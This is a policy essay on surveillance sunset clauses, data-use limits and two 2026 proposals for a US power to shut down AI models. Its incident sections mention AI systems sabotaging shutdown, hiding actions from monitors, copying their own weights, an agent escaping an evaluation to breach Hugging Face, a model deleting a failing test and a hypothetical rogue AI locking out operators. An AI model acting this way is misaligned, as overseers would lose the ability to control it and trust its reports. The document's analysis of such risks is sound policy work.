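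The deadlines still helped reformers. The three powers lapsed briefly in June 2015, and the pressure to restore them helped pass the ban on bulk collection of phone records. All three lapsed again in March 2020, and Congress has not revived them.

Most of the temporary powers became permanent within five years. Congress substantially rewrote section 215 only after Edward Snowden's leak showed how the government was using it. Gersen's argument depends on legislators learning from experience, which is difficult when the government keeps its use of a power secret.

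### What Section 702 permits

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which has had a sunset clause since 2008, lets agencies collect the emails, calls and messages of foreigners abroad and compel American companies to help. Once a year, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the categories of intelligence and the rules for handling the data, but not the individual targets. The number of targets grew from 89,138 in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025.

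Agencies may not target Americans, but they inevitably collect messages between Americans and foreign targets. They can then search the collection for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told the Senate that officials had made baseless searches for protesters, journalists, campaign donors and members of Congress.

From 2018 to 2024 the law required the FBI to get a warrant before reading Americans' data in some criminal investigations. According to Goitein, the bureau never complied. In April 2024 Congress renewed the law for only two years and replaced the warrant rule with a wider ban on searches made solely to find evidence of a crime. The ban has exceptions for evidence the government must preserve or disclose in court cases and for threats of death or serious injury. The renewal also expanded the surveillance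 power by adding international drug trafficking to its purposes and widening the range of companies that must help.

ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, gives the FBI's count of its searches for Americans' data:

| Year | FBI searches | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | – |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
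| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

Marquis (2025), in *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization*, suggested that the success of the 2024 reforms could help win support for a renewal without further changes. The fall in searches is large, but more than half of it came before those reforms became law. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) reports that all 1,081 crime-only searches in 2025 were made under the court-evidence exception.

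The count also missed searches made with an FBI filter tool that let staff review the communications of people in contact with foreign targets. The Justice Department later found that using the tool amounted to searching the raw data, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The FBI deactivated the tool but had not tracked those searches, so nobody knows how many there were. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to tools that analysts used to process messages. The American Prospect (2026) notes that the public learned of this from The New York Times.

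Court review has somewhat improved the programme's safeguards. In February 2025 the surveillance court refused the government's first application to collect intelligence on drug trafficking, because two agencies' rules did not clearly apply the stricter legal standard for information about Americans. It approved a corrected version seven weeks later. The court had no reason to reject the new purpose itself, because Congress had authorised it.

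A federal court in New York went further in *United States v. Hasbajrami*, holding that the Constitution requires a warrant for searches using an American's details, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The defendant stayed in prison, however, according to The Blaze. In its *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion*, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court still found the government's search rules constitutional, although they require no warrant.

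### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. House leaders failed to pass a five-year renewal and then an 18-month one that President Trump had demanded, so Congress extended the law to 30 April (Michigan Public, 2026). The House next passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up (The Washington Times, 2026). Both chambers then settled for an extension to 12 June. The House vote was 261 to 111 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). That is 70 percent, just enough for the third vote on Ackerman's scale but not the fourth.

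The law lapsed on 12 June, for the first time since 2008, and accounts of the reason differ. The Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* reports that Democrats blocked a short renewal in the Senate because they objected to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, as acting director of national intelligence. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) instead blames Trump for tying the renewal to a voting bill. Both could have reduced support for renewal, but neither has much to do with how well the surveillance worked, which Gersen hoped legislators would consider.

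Surveillance continued despite the lapse because a clause in the law allows collection until the court's yearly approval runs out. The court had renewed its approval in March, a month before the original deadline, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* notes that the government has also sought early renewals before previous deadlines. Companies that refuse to help risk large fines, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026). The Brennan Center for Justice reports that Yahoo refused during a similar gap in 2008, but the surveillance court ordered it to comply, and Congress later strengthened the clause.

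The clause prevents a political dispute from abruptly ending useful intelligence work. It also lets the executive continue surveillance for up to a year after Congress has declined to renew it. The Cato Institute (2026) points out that even after that, agencies could collect some foreign intelligence under other authorities.

The deadline nevertheless gave critics of the programme leverage. An amendment requiring warrants had failed in the House in 2024 on a 212–212 tie, according to Proton, a company that sells encrypted email. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) quotes Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic, as saying he had never felt so close to real reform. But on 20 November the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress began. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through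 Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to do so through the annual defence bill. Members find that bill hard to reject, so attaching a renewal to it largely removes the separate decision that a sunset clause should force.

### The cybersecurity information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits and disclosure rules when they share information about hacking with the government. Officials may use the information for cybersecurity, but also to respond to threats of death or serious economic harm and to prosecute crimes such as identity fraud and espionage. The act lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025, and a later extension ran to 30 September 2026.

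Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) explains why that deadline mattered for AI. In July 2026 the administration announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that works with AI companies to find and fix software flaws. The project relies on the act's protections to share information, and a senior official acknowledged that it would be "fundamentally challenged" without them. The Senate included key cyber authorities in a stopgap funding bill in August. Congress enacted a stopgap in early September, which probably extended the act past its deadline.

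This sunset clause takes effect faster than the one in Section 702 because companies choose whether to share information and have good reason to stop once they lose their protection. But this puts pressure on Congress to renew the act and does little to make officials use the information carefully.

### Purpose limitation in European law

Use limits restrict what officials may do with a power while they hold it. The broadest is in Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. An organisation may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not later process the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. Archiving in the public interest, research and statistics count as compatible if the organisation applies suitable safeguards.

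For other new uses, Article 6 requires the organisation to consider how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, what could happen to the people concerned, and whether safeguards such as encryption are in place. It can skip this test if those people consent, or if a European or national law permits the new use as a necessary and proportionate way to protect interests such as public security. Police work falls under a separate directive, and national security is outside the regulation.

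Purpose limitation therefore works best against officials who act without legal authority, like the police in Mainz who obtained restaurant guests' records. It did not prevent EU legislators from opening the Eurodac fingerprint database to police, though they had to do so publicly. The regulation also protects only personal data. A report about a model's ability to design a pathogen would usually contain none, so an AI safety law would need its own rule on how officials may use such reports.

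### Census and tax records

By the Second World War, American law required the Census Bureau to keep individual answers confidential. The rule did not stop the bureau from supplying tables that showed where Japanese Americans lived, because the tables named nobody. They helped the army remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. In March 1942, after the bureau had supplied the tables, the Second War Powers Act let the commerce secretary give census information to other agencies for use in the war.

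The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer found that in 1943 the bureau also gave the Treasury the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The 1942 act made this legal, so a court could hardly have stopped it by enforcing the old rule. The suspension ended in 1947, and the restored protection has been stronger. In 2010 the Justice Department concluded that the PATRIOT Act did not override census confidentiality, because Congress had not clearly said that it did.

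Tax records show how an executive can weaken a use limit without a new law. Congress strengthened tax confidentiality in 1976, after President Nixon's White House had tried to use tax information against opponents. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may share records only in cases listed in the law. One such case is a criminal investigation unrelated to tax, if investigators supply the taxpayer's name and address and explain why they need the information.

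In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed to use that exception for immigration enforcement. Immigration officials asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied about 47,000. The government argued that the statute covers all federal crimes, including wilfully refusing to leave the country after a removal order. That argument is sound for an individual suspect, but a request for more than a million addresses looks much more like a search for people to deport, which is normally a civil matter.

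A federal judge in Washington blocked further transfers in November 2025, after finding that the IRS had not made sure the requests met the law's conditions. In February 2026 the IRS acknowledged that it had wrongly disclosed information about thousands of people. The same month, in a separate case, the D.C. Circuit declined to block the agreement itself. The exception may therefore be lawful even though many of the disclosures were unlawful.

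Under both census and tax law, officials face up to five years in prison for unlawful disclosure. But federal prosecutors answer to the president, so that threat is weak when the administration wants the disclosure. Taxpayers can also sue for damages without a prosecutor's agreement.

### How *Chadha* weakened Congress

Congress could once control delegated powers more easily because many statutes let one or both houses cancel a particular use of a power by a vote that the president could not veto. Under one such statute, the House voted to reverse immigration officials' decision to suspend the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that this vote was a legislative act because it changed Chadha's legal rights, so the reversal had to pass both houses and go to the president. Justice Byron White, dissenting, counted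 nearly 200 statutes with similar provisions.

In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to comply with the Supreme Court's ruling in INS v. Chadha. Ending an emergency now requires a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so majorities in both houses could not end the border-wall emergency. Congress has ended an emergency by joint resolution only once, when President Biden signed the resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023.

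Some reform bills would make a new emergency expire after 30 days unless Congress approved it. This is compatible with *Chadha*, because the emergency would end automatically and the approval would be an ordinary law. It would also restore the advantage Gersen saw in temporary legislation, because the president would have to seek a majority to continue the emergency.

### *Freedman* and the approval of AI models

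Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore cinema manager, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censors, who would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned Freedman's conviction because the state's procedure could suppress lawful films through delay alone. The Court required three safeguards:

- The censor must go to court and prove that the law does not protect the film.
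- Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the existing situation.
- The court must decide promptly.

Later rulings relaxed the first requirement for some business licences and exempted permit systems that do not depend on content.

Whether similar safeguards would apply to AI depends partly on whether releasing a model is speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers discuss with one another, and text that people produce with a model, but probably not model weights, which are instructions to a machine. They regard mandatory approval for model releases as an "administrative prior restraint", which they expect courts to allow, partly because approval procedures include safeguards for developers. Classifying AI research as secret would face a much harder test, since the government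 would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

Optimism about approval is reasonable only if legislators write safeguards like those in *Freedman* into the law. An agency would then have a fixed number of days to approve a model or ask a judge to block it, and would have to prove that the model is dangerous. The June 2026 export order instead took effect at once and left Anthropic or its customers to go to court.

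The nearest precedent also concerned export controls. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, needed a government licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel struck down the licensing rules because they lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules, so the ruling is not binding. Mark and Scher add that Bernstein's program was an academic project, so a commercial developer would have a weaker claim.

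*Freedman*'s deadlines could be dangerous if applied to some models. A judge may need weeks to assess evidence about biological weapons, and nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them. A longer initial delay would be easier to justify for the release of weights than for a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer can still withdraw access.

### Dismissals from oversight bodies

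A president can quickly weaken a review body by removing its members. In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had found the phone-records programme illegal in 2014. This left the board with one member and no quorum. Its statute gave members fixed terms but did not expressly limit the president's power to remove them. A federal judge ruled two of the dismissals unlawful that May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July. The reduced board still published a review in September, which ODNI said found that intelligence agencies had successfully updated their privacy policies.

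The administration's constitutional argument is that voters can hold the president responsible for the executive branch only if the president can dismiss those who run it. The Supreme Court largely accepted this for the time being in *Trump v. Wilcox* (May 2025), when it let Trump keep members of two labour agencies out of office while they sued. The Court suggested that the Federal Reserve was different. In September it let him keep a member of the Federal Trade Commission out of office while her case continued.

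Clear procedural rules have not protected reviewers much better. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge found the dismissals unlawful that September but declined to reinstate the inspectors who had sued, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

A new AI safety commission therefore couldn't safely rely on fixed terms or limits on removal. Congress could give some of the work to the Government Accountability Office, whose head only Congress can remove. That office can audit an agency and publish its findings, but it can't order the agency to stop.

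### Which safeguards bind an unwilling executive?

An expiry date binds a president who wants to keep a power if existing orders end with the law or soon after. Officials then need a new vote, and companies have a legal reason to refuse their demands. The clause in Section 702 delays these effects. A president can also weaken an expiry date by switching to another statute, much as the Pentagon's second designation of Anthropic survived the ruling against the first.

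Court orders also bind the executive if someone affected learns of the use and can sue. The safeguards in *Freedman* are stronger because they require the government to start the case. The strength of a use limit depends on its exceptions and on who can enforce it. Damages suits and rules that exclude unlawfully obtained evidence don't depend on the president's cooperation, but criminal penalties for officials usually do. Even a strict limit like the one in Australia's COVIDSafe law binds the executive only until the legislature changes it.

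Reporting duties, internal approvals, advisory boards and congressional votes to end an emergency depend mostly on the president's goodwill. An agency can fail to count its searches, and a president can leave a board without a quorum. These checks can still be useful. The FBI's figures gave Congress something to debate, and the privacy board's 2014 report helped discredit bulk collection.

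## Two proposed powers to stop AI models, read clause by clause

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and two members of Congress separately proposed giving the US government an express power to stop AI models. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and leave the company to challenge it afterwards. Anthropic's framework gives legislators the option to require the government to go to court first.

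The act's sponsors are Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Among their arguments, they cite the June export order. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to stop Fable and Mythos. A law written for the purpose would at least make clear to companies and courts what the power is for. But neither proposal would stop officials from using the older laws, so the Commerce Department could still send another letter like the one in June.

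Lieu posted a draft dated 13 July and introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, ten days later. The official U.S. House record lists the introduced bill under the same long title as the draft. Broadband Breakfast's summary of the introduced bill also matches the draft on the cost and revenue thresholds, the reporting deadline, the fines and the exclusion of testing.

### What counts as an incident

In the draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the department can issue an order once a "covered incident" has occurred outside testing. Four kinds of event qualify:

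- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario"

The draft defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. It gives four examples, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission. The examples follow the word "including", so other unintended goals count too. The definition does not require any harm. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished has arguably pursued an unintended goal, so an official who wanted an incident could probably find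 one at any large developer.

There is good reason not to require harm, because a system that copies its own weights to an outside server is much easier to stop before it has hurt anyone.

Yet the trigger may miss both events that the sponsors cite: the Fable case and an OpenAI agent's July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during OpenAI's internal evaluation of an unreleased model. The draft excludes red-teaming, which it defines as requiring a controlled environment. The agent had left that environment, so the department could argue that the exclusion no longer applied. But the draft also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define, and Amazon's researchers probably found the Fable jailbreak through testing of that kind.

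The draft's timing helps explain why it fits the breach poorly. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) notes that the draft predates both Hugging Face's disclosure of the intrusion and OpenAI's admission that its models were involved.

The revenue test covers a company that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means a single model, every model is exempt in the year of its launch. Fable, for example, earned nothing in 2025. The department would presumably count all of a company's large models together, but the draft does not say so.

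### Orders, fines and appeals

The secretary of homeland security would act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. An order could require a company to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. The draft says an order "may include" these steps, so it could also require others. The main limit is that the action must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

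The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, confirm that it had obeyed, and notify users as far as practicable. Notifying users is a valuable safeguard because it would make an order hard to keep secret. The department would also have to report each order to Congress, with the finding behind it and the actions it required. The draft sets no deadline for that report and does not require a public version.

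A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

Violating the emergency provisions could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. The department must give notice and a hearing before imposing either fine. A company that ignored an order during the five days of reconsideration would risk up to $100 million in fines, and one that ignored it for 60 days would risk up to $1.2 billion.

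The draft sets no deadline for the court and does not specify how strong the government's evidence must be. The D.C. Circuit could suspend an order while it considered the case, but in April it refused to do so for Anthropic's supply-chain designation. The company has to start the case after its model has already been switched off, whereas the safeguards in *Freedman* require the government to start it.

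### What the draft leaves open

The department must update the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology within 90 days of the act becoming law, and every year after that. The thresholds Congress votes on, including the dollar threshold for training cost, might therefore last only three months, and the draft sets no upper or lower bound on the new ones. The department has to consider national security, the technology's capabilities and the burden on small businesses, but it can also consider any other factor it finds relevant.

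Lieu favours this approach in general. He said at an event on 1 December that Congress should set broad standards and let agencies carry them out, because specific requirements might need revisiting (Saxena, 2026, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*). That is a sound reason to let officials adjust a number, but a weaker one for letting a department decide, without limits, which companies must obey its own shutdown orders. Under the draft, however, officials could not redefine an incident or remove the exemption for personal, academic and non-commercial use.

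Orders have no end date, and the department does not have to lift one when the danger has passed or explain why it is still needed. Because the company must petition the court within 60 days, it would have no clear way to challenge an order that became unnecessary after that deadline. The act also has no sunset clause. Such clauses have a mixed record, but one would at least require a vote on how the department had used the power.

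The draft also exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information laws without limiting what officials may do with them. This matters more at Homeland Security than it would at a specialised AI agency, because the department also runs immigration enforcement. The records that companies must preserve after an incident could include users' conversations. The draft would not restrict how the department's investigators used those records, though other privacy laws might.

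### Could an official suspend a political group's account?

Suppose an advocacy group uses a large company's AI agent to send letters opposing the president's immigration policy, and a homeland security official wants its account suspended. The official would have to satisfy five conditions:

1. The act must cover the company and its model. It would cover most leading chatbots.
2. The account must pose a risk. The secretary can identify an account as posing a risk of a covered incident, or of a violation of any law or of the company's terms of service. Terms of service are long and a mere risk is enough, so this is easy to satisfy.
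3. A covered incident must have occurred. The clause on accounts only makes companies keep the technical ability to suspend them. The power to order a suspension depends on an incident, but a harmless loss of control would do.
4. The suspension must be proportionate to that incident. If the group had nothing to do with the incident, suspending its account would achieve nothing, and a court would probably reject the order. The official could reply that the draft lists suspension for breaching terms of service as a permitted action and does not require any link to the incident.
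5. The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Neither has to agree, and both serve the same president.

The fourth condition gives the group most of its protection, but it would give much less if the group's agent malfunctioned, for example by sending more letters after a staff member told it to stop. The official would then have an incident and an account connected to it, and could present a political decision as a response to a technical fault.

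The group would probably learn of the order, but the draft lets only the company ask for reconsideration or petition the D.C. Circuit. A company might not want to fight its regulator over one customer. The group could try its own First Amendment claim, and it would have a strong case if it could prove that officials had acted because of the group's views.

An official might not need an order to get an account suspended. The act would require companies to have a system ready for suspending accounts that the secretary identifies, so they could easily grant an informal request. Under *Vullo*, such a request is lawful unless it becomes coercive.

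### Anthropic's framework

On 10 June, two days before the export order, Anthropic (2026) published a framework under which an agency could block dangerous models. It would apply to developers that use more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

These developers would have to test for four risks, which are biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results and let an independent evaluator examine their models. An agency could act if it found one of four violations:

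- The developer did not complete and publish the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from a deployed model, even with its safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation, and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. None of these measures targets individual accounts, so they would be of little use to the official in the earlier example.

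Anthropic suggests three safeguards against overreach. The agency could be required to sue for any remedy, although in an imminent danger it might act first and have the measure reversed after a set period unless a court upheld it. It could act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. It would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standard and could not favor or disadvantage a developer for unrelated reasons. Under this last rule, officials who restricted Fable would have had to explain why they left comparable models alone.

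But the framework presents these safeguards as options that legislators can "mix and match" with the remedies, so Congress could adopt the release ban without the court and still follow the framework. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's accompanying essay, is firmer. It compares the proposed system to aviation regulation and states that the power "must be scoped" to the four risks and that there must be protection against political favouritism.

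Even with every safeguard in place, officials would keep some discretion. The agency would judge whether an evaluator was qualified, possibly without fixed criteria, so a hostile official could reject the evaluator a company had chosen. The framework also suggests that a government agency might eventually run evaluations itself. If the same agency enforced the rules, its own finding of risk would count as a listed violation, which would largely remove the limit on its discretion.

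The framework limits the use of data no better than the draft act does. Federal agencies and national laboratories would receive incident reports, and the framework states no limit on how they may use them. Its section on cyber defence also proposes a threat-intelligence unit that would combine companies' monitoring of abuse with government reports to identify who is misusing AI for hacking. The unit could help catch serious criminals, but it resembles the fusion centres, and the framework proposes no rule confining it to its original task.

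### Anthropic's interest in the rules

Anthropic would have to follow these rules itself, and critics suspect its motives. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks has said that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. On the podcast Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said trusted contacts had heard Amodei suggest that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Baker's account is second-hand, so it is weak evidence of what Amodei wants.

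The proposal itself is better evidence, though it is mixed. The revenue and spending thresholds exempt small competitors, which a company trying to keep out newcomers would not want. But the rules would make large rivals accept outside evaluators, and Anthropic has since given such evaluators permanent access (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Equal treatment would also help Anthropic because it has had repeated disputes with the administration. That does not make it a bad rule, since any developer in a dispute with a later government could rely on it too.

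### The two proposals compared

| | AI Kill Switch Act (draft) | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $100 million in training compute and at least $500 million in revenue, until the department changes the definitions | Over 10<sup>25</sup> operations, plus over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending |
| Trigger | An incident, including any loss of control | Four listed violations |
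| Measures | Any proportionate action, including account suspension and shutdown | Fines, release bans and, in extreme cases, limits on deployed models |
| Role of the courts | The company can petition after the order | The agency sues first (optional) |
| Equal treatment of developers | Not mentioned | Required (optional) |
| End of a measure | No date | Release bans end when the developer corrects the violation |
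| Other uses of data | No stated limit | No stated limit |
| Changes to coverage | The department updates the definitions every year | An agency reviews the criteria at least yearly |

The comparison somewhat favors Anthropic, because a policy paper, unlike a bill, can leave difficult wording for later. A country could reasonably adopt both powers, since the act is for emergencies and the framework is mainly for keeping dangerous models off the market.

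### Too weak or too slow?

Many critics of the act worry that it would be ineffective, rather than that it would overreach. An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that kill switches will not be a simple fix for agents that break through their guardrails. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) begins with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators. At that point, a shutdown order to the company could work only if the company could cut the power or the network connection.

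A shutdown could also cause harm if hospitals or power companies depended on the model. The draft partly deals with this by directing the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, and to consider requiring companies to be able to switch customers to a backup or an older version.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the discussion is premature. In a television interview quoted in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026), he said that AI systems could not yet seize computers and resist being shut down. He would rather require companies to monitor their systems. But a legal duty to keep a working off switch is most useful if it exists before anyone needs the switch.

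The reporting deadline is a more practical weakness. Both proposals give companies 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois will soon require most reports within 72 hours. An AI agent can do a lot of damage in two weeks. The act also deals poorly with human misuse. If a model followed a terrorist's instructions, it might not be pursuing a goal of its own, and the department might have no clear power to act until 10 people had died.

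The option of provisional measures matters because Anthropic's framework would be even slower if the agency always had to win a lawsuit first. The framework's remedies also focus on deployment, and it is unclear whether they would reach a model that a company used only internally. Amodei accepts in the essay that tougher rules may become necessary, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes.

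### Narrower wording for two clauses

Two changes to the draft act would remove most of the route to the political group's account without making the power useless in an emergency. For orders, the definition of a loss-of-control scenario could read:

> A covered technology, without permission from its developer or operator, (A) obtains its own model weights, (B) disables a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or (C) does anything else that creates an imminent risk of the deaths or damage described in paragraph (5)(B).

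This would let the department act before anyone was hurt, but not because a coding assistant had cheated on a test. Congress could keep the broader definition for incident reports, since minor failures may help officials notice a pattern. However, officials would have to wait if a system behaved strangely but the danger was not yet imminent.

The clause on suspending accounts could read:

> Suspend an account if specific evidence shows that it caused or is contributing to the incident named in the order. Lawful speech and political association are not evidence. The suspension ends after 14 days unless a court extends it, and the account holder may ask the court to end it sooner.

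Companies could still enforce their terms of service, and police could still investigate crimes with their ordinary powers. The department would lose only the ability to order suspensions for breaches unrelated to the incident.

### Where the bills stand

In late November 2026 the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. It will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first. Lieu will then chair the House Democratic caucus, so the sponsors should have a better chance if they have to reintroduce the bill. The Senate is less promising. Giella reports that in September it blocked Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to install a shutdown capability. Before the midterm elections, President Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won.

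Anthropic's framework is not a bill, but a draft bill by the company leaked in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on oversight of the most capable models. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and doubted that it was better than no law because it would have overridden so much state law. In June, Anthropic had opposed overriding state laws unless the federal rules were at least as strict as the strongest measures in its framework.

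The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published a summary of a version that would keep stricter state laws, but the text had not appeared by the end of the month. Lieu also plans to release a separate bill on testing and disclosure before the end of the year. It would set federal standards that states could strengthen.

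## When a slippery-slope argument against AI safety powers is sound

Some critics would reject even a narrowly drafted federal power to stop AI models because they expect it to lead to uses that Congress would never have approved at the start. Mayo points out in *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates* that people accept some slippery-slope arguments like this one without hesitation, though logic textbooks often list them among the fallacies. For example, most people take warnings about what cocaine use leads to seriously but laugh at the same warnings about dancing.

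### The argument in premises

Against an AI safety power, the argument has three premises:

1. The power is acceptable as officials would first use it.
2. Granting it makes a later, unacceptable use more likely.
3. That later use would be bad enough to outweigh the benefit of the power.

If all three are true, the legislature should refuse the power.

In "Slippery Slopes" (1985), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer set out what a slippery-slope argument must show. He called the first use the "instant case" and the later one the "danger case". As Mayo explains, anyone making the argument must concede that the instant case is unobjectionable in itself. The danger case must be objectionable in itself, distinguishable from the instant case, and more likely because of the instant case.

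Many objections called slippery slopes don't meet these conditions. Someone who thinks the government should never switch off a private company's model is objecting to the case at hand and doesn't need to predict anything. The complaint that the draft AI Kill Switch Act already counts a coding assistant's cheating as a loss of control is what Schauer calls an argument from excess breadth, and Congress can answer it by changing the definition.

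Repurposing often falls between a power that is written too broadly and a true slippery slope, because the loose wording permits the bad use but an official still has to choose it. LaFollette argues in *Living on a Slippery Slope* that there is usually a better argument than even a cogent slippery-slope one. When the wording is already too broad, the better argument is to point to the clause, which is more convincing than predicting how officials will use it.

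The second premise is usually the hardest to support. Schauer wrote that people who make such claims must provide "the necessary empirical support", in a passage quoted on the health-policy blog The Incidental Economist. The same post cites the law professor Andrew Koppelman, who says that Congress could in theory tax incomes at 100 percent but has no incentive to do so. Likewise, a shutdown power could let officials switch off every chatbot in the country, but that is a poor reason to refuse it. The possibility that they would use it to silence a critic is a stronger reason, because that motive is much more common.

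Volokh (2003) argues in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* that a line between good and bad uses of a power helps only if other people later keep to it. Supporters of a power often reply that legislators can draw such a line, but the legislators who grant the power may have little control over the officials who use it ten years later.

### How a first step can cause a later one

Volokh, a law professor, calls a first step a slippery slope if it materially raises the chance that others will take a later, unwelcome step. This can happen in several ways, some of which don't require anyone to change their mind.

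A first step can lower the cost of the next. In one of Volokh's examples, 20 percent of voters oppose street cameras, 20 percent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 percent want cameras with it. But 30 percent of each group that wants cameras would vote against any cameras because of the expense. A proposal for cameras with face recognition therefore fails with 42 percent of the vote, while one for plain cameras passes with 56 percent. Once the city has paid for the cameras, all 60 percent who want face recognition vote to add it.

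The draft AI Kill Switch Act could have a similar effect, because it would make companies build a system for suspending accounts that the homeland security secretary identifies. Once that system existed, each suspension would take the government almost no effort. Pre-release review could also make it easy to obstruct a company. *Locked Down*, Leicht's August 2026 essay on AI policy, predicts that officials who see models before release will realise they can delay it simply by testing slowly.

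The slippery-slope mechanism with the best evidence is that data collected for one purpose becomes easy to use for another. Police in Singapore asked for contact-tracing data because the records already existed, and the EU gave police access to its asylum fingerprint database after building it. Neither case involved AI, but incident reports and chatbot logs would also be easy for investigators to use once collected.

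A first step can also change attitudes, because people with little time to study a question may assume that whatever the law allows is probably right. Volokh's example is the 2001 debate over tracking Americans' internet use. Both sides took for granted that the government could record the telephone numbers people dialled, which the Supreme Court had allowed 22 years earlier. They argued only about whether the internet was similar.

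Voters who get used to government tests of a model's hacking abilities might come to accept tests of its political answers. Experiments in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) suggest that this depends partly on how alike the two cases seem, since people more readily put similar cases in the same category. Tests for election misinformation would therefore be more likely to lead to political control than tests for hacking.

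The evidence for changed attitudes in AI policy is mixed. Britain removed bias and free speech from its AI institute's work in 2025, while the American institute began checking Chinese models for Communist Party propaganda. Volokh expects this mechanism to be stronger where a subject is complicated and the public trusts the legal system. AI is complicated, but trust is low. *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, published by the American free-speech group FIRE, reports that 69 percent of respondents in a May 2025 poll were at least moderately concerned that officials might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected politicians.

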